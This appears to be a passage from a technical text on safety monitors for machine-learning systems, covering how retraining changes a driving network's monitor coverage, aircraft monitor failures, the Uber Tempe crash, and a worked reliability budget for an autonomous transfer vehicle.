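Most monitors have known gaps, so engineers measure their coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor prevents an accident. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car to test whether engineers can safely measure coverage once and keep the figure while the network improves. A neural network drove the car, and a conventional program used lidar to detect obstacles and brake.

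They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the same trips with the monitor switched on, to see which crashes it would have prevented. These are the results for the second and fifth versions at two of the four traffic levels:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
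|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

On its own, the fifth version drove better than the second, but it crashed more often when the monitor was switched on. It had learned to avoid many situations that the monitor could have handled, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct. Combining the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor's coverage measured on the second would have led engineers to underestimate the real crash rate by 39%.

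The difference in normal traffic could be due to chance, although the result went the same way at all four traffic levels. With the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first. Even the best network crashed about every 3.4 kilometres on its own, which is far worse than any car on the road, and the study followed only one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect exists, but that is enough to rule out a safety case that assumes constant coverage. They conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together every time the network changes. Adelard later added that an update may also require a new hazard analysis.

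The same could happen in the waste store. If the team retrains the camera's network on people kneeling in open aisles, the network's test score may rise sharply, but the vehicle may become hardly any safer because the scanner already detects most of those people.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem because it assumes that an imperfect monitor prevents nothing. Retraining can change p_A but not p_B. Under this cautious assumption, a monitor with known gaps does not lower the bound, even if it prevents three crashes out of four.

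### Alarms that were wrong, ignored or switched off

Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft, where a simple monitor checks a complex system and raises an alarm if the system violates a safety property. The aircraft guidelines they cite suggest that a Level A function can consist of a Level C operating channel and a Level A monitor. A neural network could potentially serve as the operating channel, because the draft aviation standard covers networks up to Level C, but regulators would have to accept the combination for learned components.

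A 1997 incident shows how such a monitor can go wrong. While the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll above that rate as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the main displays for a while. The monitor met its requirement, but the requirement failed to allow for real rolls that fast.

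In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel control computer in charge was sending correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level, but the warning computer was programmed to ignore that device's alarm unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, a property taken from the safety case. Monitoring it could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

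The Tempe crash involved a protective system that the developer had switched off. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90 under the control of Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting.

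According to the NTSB's timeline, as summarised by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path. Only 1.2 seconds before impact did it determine that a collision was imminent. KPBS (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that Uber's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The operator was watching a video, as Fortune (2019) reports, and Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan.

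The Volvo came with a collision avoidance system that could brake automatically, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber said the system was designed for a human driver and was incompatible with Uber's own. Two systems that control the same brake can indeed interfere with each other, but disabling Volvo's left an inattentive operator as the only backup. An independent braking system would have given the car another chance to stop without relying on Uber's classification of the person ahead.

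Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That corrects the system's response to this encounter, but it does not replace a second braking system, which might also help in encounters nobody has foreseen.

The transfer vehicle can avoid such conflicts by letting any channel apply the brake and none release it or overrule another. The network can then cause a needless stop, but it can't cancel a stop triggered by the interlock.

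### A speed limit and a light curtain

The team can now add two conventional parts to the vehicle's interlock and camera. A speed limiter cuts the motor's power if the vehicle exceeds 0.3 metres per second in an aisle. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the entrance to each aisle, stops the vehicle inside when anyone breaks a beam. The curtain works equally well for a visitor in a grey coat and for a technician who will later kneel behind a package, because both must walk through the entrance.

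The curtain must also be off for a few seconds while the vehicle passes through the entrance, and somebody could slip in beside the vehicle. An operator might also restart the vehicle while somebody is still in the aisle. Suppose these events account for one of the ten yearly entries, and the curtain handles the other nine. There is then one demand a year on the interlock and camera instead of ten. To keep to one collision in 10,000 years, they may fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, rather than 1 in 100,000.

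The interlock fails on 1 demand in 1,000, so the network has to detect nine out of ten of the people whom the interlock misses:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The 0.1 refers only to people the interlock has missed, so this calculation does not assume that the two detectors fail independently. By the earlier figures, half of these people are mostly hidden, and the camera misses half of those. The camera thus detects only about 75% of the people the interlock misses, which would mean a collision about once in 4,000 years.

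The speed limit may close the gap. At 1 metre per second, a detector has to find a person by the time the vehicle is 3 metres away. At 0.3 metres per second, the vehicle can still stop from 0.33 metres, so the camera has almost nine more seconds and a much closer view. A boot that a package hides at 3 metres may be visible at 1 metre. The team has to measure how much this helps.

The requirements are now divided like this:

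| Requirement | Part that meets it | How far the trace goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when somebody enters the aisle | Light curtain | To individual components |
| Stay at or below 0.3 m/s in an aisle | Speed limiter | To individual components |
| Stop for any object that the scanner detects within 3 m | Interlock | To individual lines of code |
| Report at least 90% of people in the path whom the interlock misses, before the vehicle is within 0.4 m of them | Camera's network | To the network as a whole |

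The last row is the requirement that still applies to the network. To support it with 95% confidence, the team needs 29 representative encounters in which the interlock misses the person, and the network must detect the person in all of them. The original claim of 1 failure in 100 demands needed 299. Finding suitable encounters will take some work, because the team has to discover where the scanner fails. If better access control reduced unnoticed entries to one in ten years, the interlock alone would meet the target, and the network would have no safety requirement.
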